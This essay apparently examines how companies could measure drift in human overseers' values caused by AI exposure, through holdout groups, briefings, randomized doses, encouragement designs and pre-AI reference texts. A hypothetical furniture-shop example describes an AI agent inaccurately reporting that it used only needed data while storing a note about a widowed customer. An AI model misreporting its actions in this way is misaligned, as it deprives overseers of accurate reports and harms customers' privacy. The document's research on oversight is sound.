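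Recchia's team then ran an experiment with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes checking it online without AI. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

People who saw GPT-4's suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and people who didn't got 74%. The first group would have scored 75% by accepting every suggestion. Doing their own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, although the increase was larger when the answers were right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4.

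Holdout members who read an agent's justification for its conduct might approve because they do not know enough to find a flaw. Their agreement with the overseers would then be weak evidence of either group's values.

Later experiments have examined more closely whether people with AI help can still catch its errors. Xu's team showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had little confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions, but they did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong. Shi's team found that committees correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe robot plans without help but only 81.2% after seeing candidate answers from Sonnet, though again the assistance may not have caused the difference.

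### Exposed overseers may lose skill too

A gap in competence can also open because the exposed overseers get worse. The best-known evidence of this deskilling is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The centres introduced AI that points out possible growths but still did some examinations without it. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

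The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall in the detection rate. One possibility is workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). A change in the sex ratio of patients is a less convincing explanation. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen.

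*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly persuasive, because the average number of adenomas found per examination did drop, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small for the drop to reach statistical significance (P = 0.07). The number of advanced adenomas, however, hardly changed.

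A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The confidence interval excludes a decline as large as the one in Poland, although the two studies counted different growths.

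Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If that explains the difference, a company that tests its overseers during their normal work may find a loss of skill that would disappear after a break. A break before testing would help separate such a loss from value drift.

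Randomized experiments show that AI can reduce unaided performance in the short run. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The drop was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. People who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

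The effect appeared after about 15 minutes, and the experiment did not test how long it lasted. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a longer study that is closer to an overseer's job. People who checked claims with AI did better while they had its help, but their accuracy on new claims, measured immediately after they used it, declined over several weeks.

Overseers who lost the habit of checking might miss more of an agent's mistakes and so approve more of its work. A company could wrongly conclude that they had become more tolerant. To check for this, it could include cases with known factual answers and see whether either group's accuracy had changed.

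### Judging how an agent handled a customer's data

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints, and a customer writes that her sofa is late. The agent reads her order and her old messages, one of which mentions that her husband died. It sends her name, address and phone number to the delivery firm's AI agent and arranges a new delivery date. It also stores a note that she is a widow, so it can be tactful in future. It then reports that it used only the data it needed. Overseers and holdout members rate how acceptable its conduct was.

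The overall rating combines several questions, only some of which are about values.

| Question | What a judge needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent open, send and store? | Technical knowledge, to read its logs |
| Could it have arranged the delivery without the old messages? | Technical knowledge of its tools |
| Who can read the note, and how long will it last? | Technical knowledge of its memory |
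| Did the law and the shop's rules allow all this? | Legal knowledge |
| Would customers expect it? | Knowledge of current habits |
| Was the note considerate or intrusive? | Values |
| Does a quicker delivery justify the loss of privacy? | Values |
| If the report was inaccurate, how serious is that? | Values |

Someone has to examine an agent's logs, because its report is a poor guide to what it did. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers tried to tell from text alone whether an AI had followed instructions about how to do a task. The test was deliberately hard, and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 responses in which the AI had complied. An overseer may know to ask for the logs, but a holdout member who has never used an agent may not know they exist.

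Knowing the law is not enough to judge this work either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that data-protection and AI laws rely on human oversight, and asks what must be true of the human for that safeguard to work. It also notes that the usual models of oversight assume the software gives a person a result to act on, but the shop's agent had shared the customer's details before anyone reviewed its work.

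Customer expectations are the hardest to classify. Suppose most shops' agents now keep personal notes and few customers object. An informed judge should know this fact. But people often accept a practice because it has become normal, so telling holdout members about it may also shift their values in the same direction as the overseers'. I think the company should ask for ratings before and after it reveals how common the practice is, so that holdout members give at least one answer that this information hasn't influenced.

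### Separating facts from values

The company could have technical staff establish the facts, then ask both groups only the value questions. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, which is a reason to leave value questions to people. But someone who knows how much they value privacy can still misjudge a case if they have the facts wrong.

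Legal review shows how a judgment can be split into smaller questions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with judges and court attorneys in Los Angeles on debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. They divided each review into seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time, and wrote detailed instructions for checking each one. Law students who followed the instructions agreed with one another on 88 to 100% of verdicts, depending on the requirement. Legislators and courts had already decided which requirements mattered. Nobody has decided that for most of what AI agents do, so the company would have to choose the questions itself.

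AI can influence the unexposed group's judgments through the people who establish the facts. Those people will probably use AI because it can help them work more accurately and quickly. In a separate experiment by Worledge and colleagues, law students with an AI assistant that cited the case files were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without it. An exposed fact-finder might leave out the customer's old messages because reading them no longer seems remarkable. People from both groups should therefore be able to ask for missing facts.

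Splitting a case into parts can also make a problem with the whole harder to notice. Xu's team had an AI split questions into smaller ones and pass the uncertain ones to people. This improved accuracy on tests of factual research and reading, but not on any of the three tests of deception. The team thinks the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI was acting deceptively. In the furniture case, a judge might find each step harmless and still object to the agent having built a profile of a grieving customer. Both groups should therefore see an account of the whole episode before they answer the separate questions.

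Even accurate answers to narrow questions can mislead. In a case that Shi's team describes, raters chose between two chatbot replies about the harmful effects of music. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had seen. The user and all three unaided raters preferred that reply. Three other raters saw the comparison divided into smaller questions that an AI had already answered. The AI correctly noted that the user's message did not mention a film, but it also judged the other reply better overall. All three of these raters chose the other reply. None of the raters could see the earlier conversation, which might have explained the question about the film. The AI's overall verdict may have influenced the raters more than its narrow answers did, so a statement of facts for a holdout should leave out any such verdict.

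### Briefings written by people

A written briefing could explain what an agent's memory is, who can read it and what happened in the case. People should write the briefing, and it should give evidence instead of a recommendation. The choice between evidence and a recommendation matters even when AI supplies the material. In Jain's experiments, raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence. Showing them only its evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on difficult questions that the AI got right, and did not lower it on those the AI got wrong.

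More guidance does not always help people judge an AI's work. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4's research suggestions did not help people find its mistakes. Experts reviewed the suggestions for questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A company should have experts test a briefing in a similar way before using it.

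The briefing can expose judges to AI's influence, because its writers live with AI and may have absorbed its way of dividing up a problem. Judges also read AI output directly when a case includes the agent's messages to the customer. A human paraphrase avoids this, but it can remove the tone that helps people recognise manipulation. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that non-experts can use tone and confidence to judge whether an expert is trustworthy, and a paraphrase would remove these cues too. The company could show original messages only when the wording matters and record how much AI text each member has read.

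A briefing also cannot replace experience. Someone who has supervised hundreds of agents may sense that a log is incomplete, while a newly briefed reader has only the facts that the briefing's writer thought to include.

The company can use briefings to estimate how much of a gap comes from ignorance. It could randomly give half of each group the briefing and the other half only a short description of the case. These average ratings are invented:

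| | Short description | Full briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed overseers | 60 | 60 |
| Holdout | 45 | 57 |

The briefing narrows the gap from 15 points to 3, so ignorance probably accounts for most of the gap. This assumes the briefing informs people without persuading them. Authors who disagree about the case could write the briefing together, or write separate versions so the company can check whether the results differ. The design also makes each comparison less precise, because it divides a holdout that may already be small.

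### Familiar analogues

The company could avoid technical explanations by describing a similar case without AI. For example, a clerk at a furniture shop reads a customer's old letters, passes her details to the driver and writes in her file that she is a widow. Holdout members can judge this from their own experience, without reading any AI output. Exposure to AI can still bias the comparison if the person who chooses it has come to think of agents as ordinary staff.

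The analogue leaves out much of what makes the new case difficult. A clerk reads a few letters, forgets most of them and eventually leaves the job, whereas an agent may search every message the shop has received and keep its notes indefinitely. The delivery firm's agent may do the same. Some people may also object to a machine keeping the note even if they would not mind a clerk doing so. That difference is a value judgment, and it could change with exposure to AI.

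The company could check the analogue by asking informed overseers to rate both the clerk version and the agent version. If the ratings match, the analogue is more likely to capture what matters to those overseers, although other people may see the cases differently. If the ratings differ, the company could change one detail at a time, for example by supposing that the clerk has a perfect memory or copies the file for every branch. Each change makes the analogue more accurate but less familiar, so the holdout's experience becomes less useful.

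### Training without AI

Human teachers could train the holdout in data protection, teach them to read logs and have them practise on past cases. Practice seems to help. Among the raters in Jain's studies, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, the AI's evidence no longer improved their answers on difficult questions, and also seeing its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. However, many people in the pool had used AI assistance between those rounds, so it is unclear how much they could have learned without it.

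Training without AI may also teach some skills less well. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) reports that doctors who learned with AI later performed better without it than doctors who trained conventionally. The study looked back at only six endoscopists, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that AI always harms learning. Holdout members would also miss the experience of watching an agent fail and finding out why.

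A training course would expose the holdout group to some AI influence through the practice cases and through teachers who use AI. The teachers' feedback could be a larger problem. If a teacher marks an answer wrong because it conflicts with the company's current policy, the holdout will learn the values of the people who wrote the policy, and those values may have drifted. Teachers should therefore correct factual mistakes and leave value judgments unmarked. The exposed overseers should take the same course, so that the training does not create a difference between the groups. The company would have to update the course as agents change, and the holdout would learn a little more from each update about a world in which people use AI.

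## Can partial or randomized exposure replace isolation?

Partial or randomized exposure can show whether using more AI, or a different AI, changes overseers' values, but it can't show how much AI has changed them in total. Researchers can give overseers different amounts of access to AI, encourage a random half of them to use it more, or give them the same tool on different dates. None of these designs requires anyone to live without AI for years, so recruits are easier to find and know enough about AI to judge the same cases.

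### Different amounts of AI

A dose-response curve shows how an outcome changes with the amount of exposure. To estimate one, a company could randomly assign overseers to use AI for 10, 20 or 30 hours a week, measure how much each group's moral ratings change, and fit a line through the results:

change = a + b × hours

Here b is the extra drift for each weekly hour of AI exposure, and a is the change expected at zero hours, which the company uses as its estimate of the natural shift.

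If overseers choose their own hours, the line may only reflect what sort of person uses AI heavily. Someone who is warming to the idea of confiding in a chatbot will probably start doing so more often, so heavy users' ratings would rise faster even if AI influenced nobody. Random assignment removes this bias as long as the company groups people by the hours it assigned them. Those who exceed a 10-hour limit are likely to be the keenest users, and moving them into the 20-hour group would bring the bias back.

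The line is also a poor guide to what happens below the lowest dose. Suppose that the natural shift is 3 points, and that AI adds up to 5 more, mostly in the first few hours of weekly use:

change = 3 + 5 × (1 − e^(−0.15 × hours))

| Weekly hours of AI | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| 10 | +6.9 |
| 20 | +7.8 |
| 30 | +7.9 |

A company that fitted a straight line to these averages would estimate the natural shift at 6.5 points and the effect of 30 hours at 1.5, when the true figures are 3 and 4.9. The line comes within 0.3 points of every average, so the company couldn't detect the error from the data. A quadratic curve passes through all three averages exactly but still puts the natural shift at 5.2. If drift instead began only above 10 hours, a straight line would overstate the effect.

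Extrapolation also reduces precision. Suppose the company divides 800 overseers equally among the three doses, with the same variance as in the earlier calculations. Even if the true relationship were a straight line, the company could reliably detect the effect of 30 hours only if it were about 5.6 points or larger. With 400 people at 30 hours and 400 at zero, it could detect an effect of 3.1 points. Recruiting people who use AI for an hour or two a week would help more than adding people at 20 hours, but many professionals would refuse such a low limit, as some of METR's developers refused to do half their work without AI.

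### Five versions of one chatbot

A dose can also be the strength of some feature of the AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, for example by joking, showing emotion and confiding in them. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and trained a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that changes the model's behaviour when added to the lists it uses internally to represent text. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by λ, which ran from −1, where the chatbot was cold and formal, to +1, where it sought a relationship most strongly. At 0 the model behaved as usual.

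In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each received one of five doses at random and talked with the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. 1,820 people reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the doses. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

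People found the chatbot most engaging at a λ of 0.5, and less so at 1. A trial that compared only the two extremes would have missed this peak. The team found it by fitting a curve of the form

Y = β₀ + β₁λ + β₂λ² + β₃λ³

and checking whether the squared and cubed terms improved the fit. Attachment to the chatbot, such as sadness when the week's conversations ended, also peaked at 0.5. But belief that AI systems really are conscious rose in a roughly straight line as the dose increased. Overseers' views on privacy, honesty and fairness could likewise follow curves of different shapes, so a company should fit a separate curve for each.

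The effect of a dose also changed with time. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. If a company estimated its curve from the first week of use, the curve would be wrong for the first year.

People who talked with relationship-seeking versions of an AI for four weeks scored 4.9 points higher on belief in AI consciousness than people who talked with relationship-avoiding ones. After a single session, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such beliefs shift only with repeated exposure. However, the four-week participants answered right after their last conversation, while the single-session participants answered a month after theirs, so a single session may have had an effect that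 faded before it was measured.

Steering is practical for a study of overseers because everyone keeps an AI assistant, so nobody has a reason to refuse. Users also can't easily override the dose. When the team simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner, the steered versions hardly changed, while models given only written instructions changed a great deal. A company could use the method to learn whether an assistant that argues for its verdicts shifts overseers' values more than one that simply lists evidence, but not how either compares with having no assistant, because a λ of 0 still gives an ordinary chatbot. The trials also included weekly conversations about moral dilemmas, but Kirk and colleagues are reporting those results separately.

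### A few AI ideas or many

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) varied how many AI-written ideas people read. The researchers showed 844 volunteers sets of six example uses for an everyday object, such as a tyre, and asked them to add a creative idea of their own. People had written all six examples in the control condition. ChatGPT had written two of them in the low-exposure conditions and more in the high-exposure conditions. The researchers labelled the AI ideas for only some participants.

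The human examples came from earlier participants in the same condition, in chains of 20 people. An idea influenced by AI could therefore influence the next person in the chain, but it could not enter a control chain. The experiment works like a set of small societies with different amounts of AI, so it captures some second-hand influence as well as direct influence.

High exposure to AI ideas made people's own ideas more different from one another, whether or not the AI ideas were labelled. Low exposure had a much smaller effect, and only when the AI ideas were unlabelled. Neither level of exposure changed how original people's ideas were on average. A company that compared only average ratings could miss a similar effect among its overseers.

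The control condition did not guarantee that participants were unexposed to AI ideas. They answered up to five times, each time about a new object and in a new condition, so someone in a control chain for tyres might have read ChatGPT's ideas about shoes a minute earlier. The task also measured creativity rather than values, but the design would be easy to adapt. Raters could read a discussion of a moral case with no, few or many AI-written comments, then add a comment for the next rater to read.

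### Encouraging people to use AI

In an encouragement design, researchers randomize a nudge, such as a free subscription or a bonus, and let people decide whether to respond. The nudge serves as an instrument, meaning that it changes people's exposure and affects the outcome only through that exposure.

Suppose that 60% of a company's overseers use AI heavily. The company offers a random half of its overseers free access to a better model, and heavy use in that half rises to 75%. At the end of the study, the encouraged half's ratings are 0.75 points higher on average than the other half's. If the offer doesn't lead anyone to use less AI, overseers fall into three groups:

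| What the overseer would do | Share | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI heavily with or without the offer | 60% | 0 |
| Use AI heavily only with the offer | 15% | 0.75 |
| Not use AI heavily in either case | 25% | 0 |

The whole difference comes from the 15% whose behaviour the offer changed, so heavy use must have raised their ratings by 0.75 ÷ 0.15 = 5 points. Statisticians call this calculation the Wald estimator:

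effect = (Y₁ − Y₀) ÷ (D₁ − D₀)

Y₁ and Y₀ are the average ratings with and without encouragement, and D₁ and D₀ are the corresponding shares of people who use AI heavily. The result is called a local average treatment effect because it applies only to compliers, the people who respond to the encouragement.

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that instrumental variables can be used to estimate a treatment's effect even when every group contains some treated people. Earlier results had required a group whose members had no chance of treatment. The proof is useful for studying AI because groups with no chance of exposure to it are disappearing. One of their examples is the US draft lottery during the Vietnam War, which assigned men random numbers based on their birth dates. Men with low numbers were more likely to serve, so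 economists could use the numbers to estimate how military service affected later earnings. The estimate applies only to men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one.

### What the method assumes

A company can check that the nudge changed how much people use AI. It has to argue for the other two assumptions, because no data can confirm them.

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the nudge affects ratings only by changing AI use. Randomizing the nudge does not guarantee this. If the nudge were a training course, it might cover the ethics of AI, or overseers might take the course as a hint about what their employer wants to hear. The Wald estimator magnifies such effects. If the course itself raised ratings by 0.3 points, dividing by 0.15 would turn that into 2 points of apparent drift.

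Dividing people into heavy users and everyone else can also violate the restriction. Suppose "heavy" means at least 10 hours a week. An offer that takes someone from 2 hours to 8 may change their values, but they still don't count as a heavy user, so the estimator wrongly attributes their drift to the 15%. A company can reduce this problem by measuring how much each person uses the AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, did this. It gave randomly chosen staff access to an AI assistant and estimated the effect of a higher rate of use among those whose use rose as a result.

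Monotonicity is the assumption that the nudge does not lead anyone to use AI less. Overseers who dislike pressure might violate it by cutting back in response to repeated reminders. Suppose the reminders move 20% of overseers into heavy use and 5% out of it, for a net increase of 15 percentage points. If heavy use would shift the ratings of the first group by 5 points and those of the second by 20, the changes cancel out, and the company finds no effect even though AI affects both groups. Free access seems less likely than repeated reminders to make people use AI less.

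### How many people it takes

An encouragement design needs a very large sample because most people ignore the nudge. In the example, an effect of 5 points produces a difference of only 0.75 points between the two halves. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the rise in heavy use, and 1/0.15² is about 44. The table gives the number of people needed to detect a 5-point effect on compliers reliably, with the variance assumed earlier.

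| Rise in heavy use | Sample multiplied by | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 | 150 |
| 50 points | 4 | 600 |
| 30 points | 11 | 1,700 |
| 15 points | 44 | 6,700 |
| 5 points | 400 | 60,000 |

With 400 people in each group and a 15-point rise, a company could reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more. Doubling the rise to 30 points cuts the required sample by three quarters, so spending more on each nudge may be better value than recruiting more people.

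The undivided difference of 0.75 is sometimes the more useful figure. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers randomly allowed some students to use AI. They estimated the effects of both permission and use, because institutions can decide whether to allow AI but cannot make students use it. A company deciding whether to buy its overseers a subscription is in a similar position. But if it wants to know how heavy use affects an overseer's values, it needs the Wald estimate.

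### People who would use AI anyway

The 5 points apply only to the 15% of overseers whose AI use the offer changed. Random assignment puts equal shares of the 60% who would use AI heavily anyway in both halves, so their drift cancels out. The company would get the same result whether they had drifted by 20 points or not at all. A company has most reason to worry about these people, because they are the majority of its overseers and have probably used AI the most.

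The share of overseers who use AI heavily without encouragement will grow as AI use spreads. If it reached 90%, encouragement could raise heavy use by at most 10 percentage points, and the study would need at least 100 times as many people as one with full compliance.

The company could instead encourage people to use less AI, but the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that the heaviest users would be the hardest to persuade. A study that paid people to cut down would therefore mostly measure the effect on those who didn't care much about AI. It would also miss any influence that lasts after people cut down, and the experiment on X's feed suggests that some might.

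### Handing out tools on random dates

A company introducing a new AI tool can randomize when each overseer receives it. The people still waiting act as a temporary holdout. Everyone gets the tool in the end, which should make the wait easier to accept.

Suppose 400 overseers start using the tool in four groups of 100, at six-month intervals. After six months, the company can compare the first group with the 300 people who haven't started, and can reliably detect a drift as small as about 5 points. After 18 months, just before the last group starts, it can compare 18 months of use with none, but with only 100 people on each side, the smallest drift it can reliably detect is about 6 points. Once the last group starts, the company can compare only people who have used the tool for different lengths of time.

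The company should compare new users only with people who are still waiting for the tool. Suppose the tool moves people's ratings by 3 points in their first six months and by 2 more in the next six. While the second group drifts by 3 points, the first drifts by another 2, so if the company used the first group as its baseline, it would estimate the effect at 1 point instead of 3.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a short version of this design, in which professors in the control group introduced their own AI tools the next term. The analysis allows for separate effects of using AI in the current term and having introduced it in an earlier one.

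When access is staggered, overseers waiting for a tool may try something similar at home, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The last group may also start with a newer model than the first group did. If overseers already use AI, staggered access can measure only what the new tool adds.

### When television and Facebook arrived

Researchers who could not control how a technology spread have made use of the fact that it reached different places at different times. *Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour* (Joy, 1978) studied three small towns in British Columbia. In 1973 one of them, which the researchers called Notel, could not yet receive television. The researchers returned in 1975, two years after Notel got its first channel. They later reported that Notel's children had become more physically and verbally aggressive in the playground.

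On the South Atlantic island of St Helena, by contrast, Charlton, Panting and colleagues found few changes in children's behaviour after television arrived. For *Children's Playground Behaviour Across Five Years of Broadcast Television*, they filmed children aged 3 to 8 before the arrival and children of similar ages in the same playgrounds five years later. Either study's result could be due to something else that happened in the same years, such as a new teacher or a change in the local economy, because television reached only one community in each study. Filming more children would not solve this problem. A company that withheld AI from a single office would face it too.

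Studies of many places are more reliable. American cities began getting television after the Second World War, but regulators halted its expansion from 1948 to 1952, so some cities got it years before others. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the later test scores of children who grew up with and without it. They estimated a modest gain of about 0.02 standard deviations for each preschool year with television, although Maclean's reported in *Go ahead, watch some TV* that children with early access did noticeably better. The economists' stronger finding was that they could rule out harm of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year.

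Facebook opened to 775 American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the opening dates with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. After Facebook reached a college, its students' scores on an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers equate this to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%.

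Because Facebook reached whole colleges quickly, the estimate includes the effects of classmates' use as well as a student's own. Braghieri and colleagues point out that experiments paying isolated individuals to use less social media miss this influence. Encouraging individual overseers to use AI has the same weakness, but comparing whole workplaces would include colleagues' influence on one another.

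Facebook did not choose colleges at random. It began at Harvard, and the colleges it reached early may have been changing differently from the rest. The researchers therefore had to assume parallel trends, meaning that early and late colleges would have changed in the same way without Facebook. They tested this assumption in several ways. One test, which doesn't depend on parallel trends across colleges, compared students at the same college and in the same survey round who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. It suggested that the harm grew with exposure, over periods of up to two and a half years.

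The result may not apply to later versions of the site. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on the study, notes that Facebook in those years had profiles and friends but no feed of content. AI models change faster than Facebook did, so estimates of their effects could go out of date sooner.

Chatbots have no close equivalent of Facebook's spread from college to college, because much of the world could reach them through the same websites at about the same time. But hospitals, schools and law firms have adopted official AI tools on different dates. Researchers could survey staff before and after adoption and compare early adopters with late ones, although staff who already use chatbots on their own phones would weaken the comparison.

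### Which design to choose

A laboratory with 40 overseers should use staggered access, giving each new tool to a random half of them some months before the other half. This design could reliably detect a drift of about 14 points on a 100-point scale for each tool. Repeating it for four tools, with a new random order each time, would reduce the detectable average effect to about 7 points if the errors were independent. An encouragement design would be useless because, with 20 people in each group and a rise in use of 15 percentage points, it could reliably detect only a drift of about 91 points or more.

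Randomized doses would suit a firm that supplies raters, because it controls the software they use. A large firm such as Mercor may also have enough raters to detect a drift of 1 point. The firm could randomly vary the share of cases that come with AI assistance and give some raters no assistance, so it would not have to extrapolate to zero exposure at work. Many of its raters would still use AI at home.

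For a national survey, I think encouragement is the best choice. A survey organisation cannot control the tools people use, but it can offer a random sample free subscriptions and lessons. It should concentrate on people who use little AI, because they have the most room to respond. If the offer raised heavy use by 30 points, about 3,300 people in total would be enough to detect a 5-point effect. The survey should also ask when each person's workplace introduced AI, so researchers can compare workplaces that adopted it at different times.

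All three should still include some never-users if they can find them. Even a small group with no exposure would help show whether a dose-response curve bends below the lowest dose. Without that group, a laboratory or rating firm would have to guess the curve's shape there.

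## Can pre-AI texts, and models trained on them, stand in for unexposed people?

Surveys and texts from before AI chatbots can show how far overseers' values have moved since a given date, but not how much of that movement AI caused. A frozen reference is a record or model of human judgment fixed at a date before AI could have influenced it. Later exposure to AI cannot change the answers people gave to a survey in 2018, whereas a holdout member may still be exposed by reading an AI-edited newspaper. A frozen reference also requires nobody to give up AI, and it has no participants who could drop out later.

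### Surveys that repeat their questions

Some survey questions have stayed the same for decades. The General Social Survey has been run in the United States since 1972, and the World Values Survey covers dozens of countries. A company could ask its overseers one of these surveys' questions, with the original wording and answer options, and compare their answers with those from before chatbots.

People's values were already changing a great deal in those years. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) took 408 repeated questions from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, and compared an early year with a recent one for each question and country. This gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022.

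They measured change with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance answers must move along the scale to turn the old set into the new one. They divided it by the longest possible move, so the result runs from 0 to 1. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who considered army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. Answers moved about 0.76 of a step on average, out of a possible three, so the distance is about 0.25. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, so comparing only the most common answers would not have shown the change.

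About three quarters of the pairs moved by more than 0.03, and a fifth moved by at least 0.10. Some of the smallest shifts are probably sampling error, because Saha and colleagues accepted samples as small as 500 people, and two samples of that size can differ by about 0.02 by chance. ChatGPT cannot explain the larger shifts, because it was released in November 2022. If overseers' answers in 2026 differ from the public's answers in 2018, the difference may continue a change that was already under way.

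These surveys generally question new people each time, so part of the change they record comes from younger generations replacing older ones rather than from people changing their minds. An overseer's drift, however, happens within one person. The archives also cover only the questions someone thought to ask, so a company will not find answers from 2018 on whether an AI agent may keep a note that a customer is a widow.

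### Text from before late 2022

Text covers far more subjects than surveys do. Researchers value archives that closed before ChatGPT's release because AI has written or edited a growing share of the web since then. People often compare these archives to steel made before the first nuclear test in 1945. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors sought out that steel because radioactive particles from nuclear tests got into newer metal.

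The simplest way to extract attitudes from text is to count words. Science News' *AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?* describes a study in which researchers counted terms such as "lovesick" and "star-crossed" in summaries of stories to see whether romantic love became more common as societies grew richer. Another method, word embedding, represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. If "chatbot" moved closer to "friend" and further from "tool" between two archives, people had probably begun to write about chatbots differently. Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD* describes such measures as indirect proxies for psychological traits.

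Researchers can also train a separate model on each period's text and compare the models' answers. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules”* (2025) did this with 593 works of fiction from 1950 to 2019. The share of answers that portrayed women in leadership roles rose from 8% for the 1950s model to 22% for the 2010s model. But more women became leaders over those decades, so the fiction may reflect a change in the world as well as in attitudes.

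A more direct method than any of these is to have someone read each passage and label it as approving or disapproving. But the labels can reflect the reader's own time as well as the text's. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) used six language models to judge how warm the weather was in German texts from several centuries. All six overestimated the warmth, by an amount that depended on the period, and removing clues to the date did not eliminate the bias. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was much less reliable at labelling emotion and irony in seventeenth-century English books than its high overall accuracy suggested. Text from 2021 should cause fewer such errors because its language is almost the same as today's.

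Human readers could have a similar bias. If exposed staff label an archive from 2019, their own drift may affect the labels. A company could reduce this problem by having holdout members label old and new passages in random order, with the dates removed.

Many people are missing from text archives. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that published writing disproportionately reflects the experience of elites. The pre-2022 web includes many more kinds of people, but someone with no strong opinion about privacy is unlikely to post about it. An employer's records may be a better source. If a company kept its content moderators' decisions from 2020, it could give today's overseers the same cases and compare the decisions, though it would have to allow for changes in its rules.

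### Models trained only on old text

Archived texts may not address a new question, so researchers have looked for ways to simulate answers from the period. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 2005 does not work well. Saha and colleagues asked six models to predict survey answers for an early and a recent year. Where real opinion had shifted noticeably, both predictions were closer to the real answers from the same year in 80 to 87% of cases. Each prediction was closest to the real answers from its own year in only 9 to 15%. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding that instructing a model to ignore what it knows still leaves a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance.

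Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on text from before a cutoff date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained almost entirely on digitized books from Harvard's libraries. *History LLMs*, from a Zurich team, describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoffs. In the table, a parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word.

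| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 |
| Families for financial research | up to 4 billion | about 100 billion tokens per year | every year from 2000 to 2024 |

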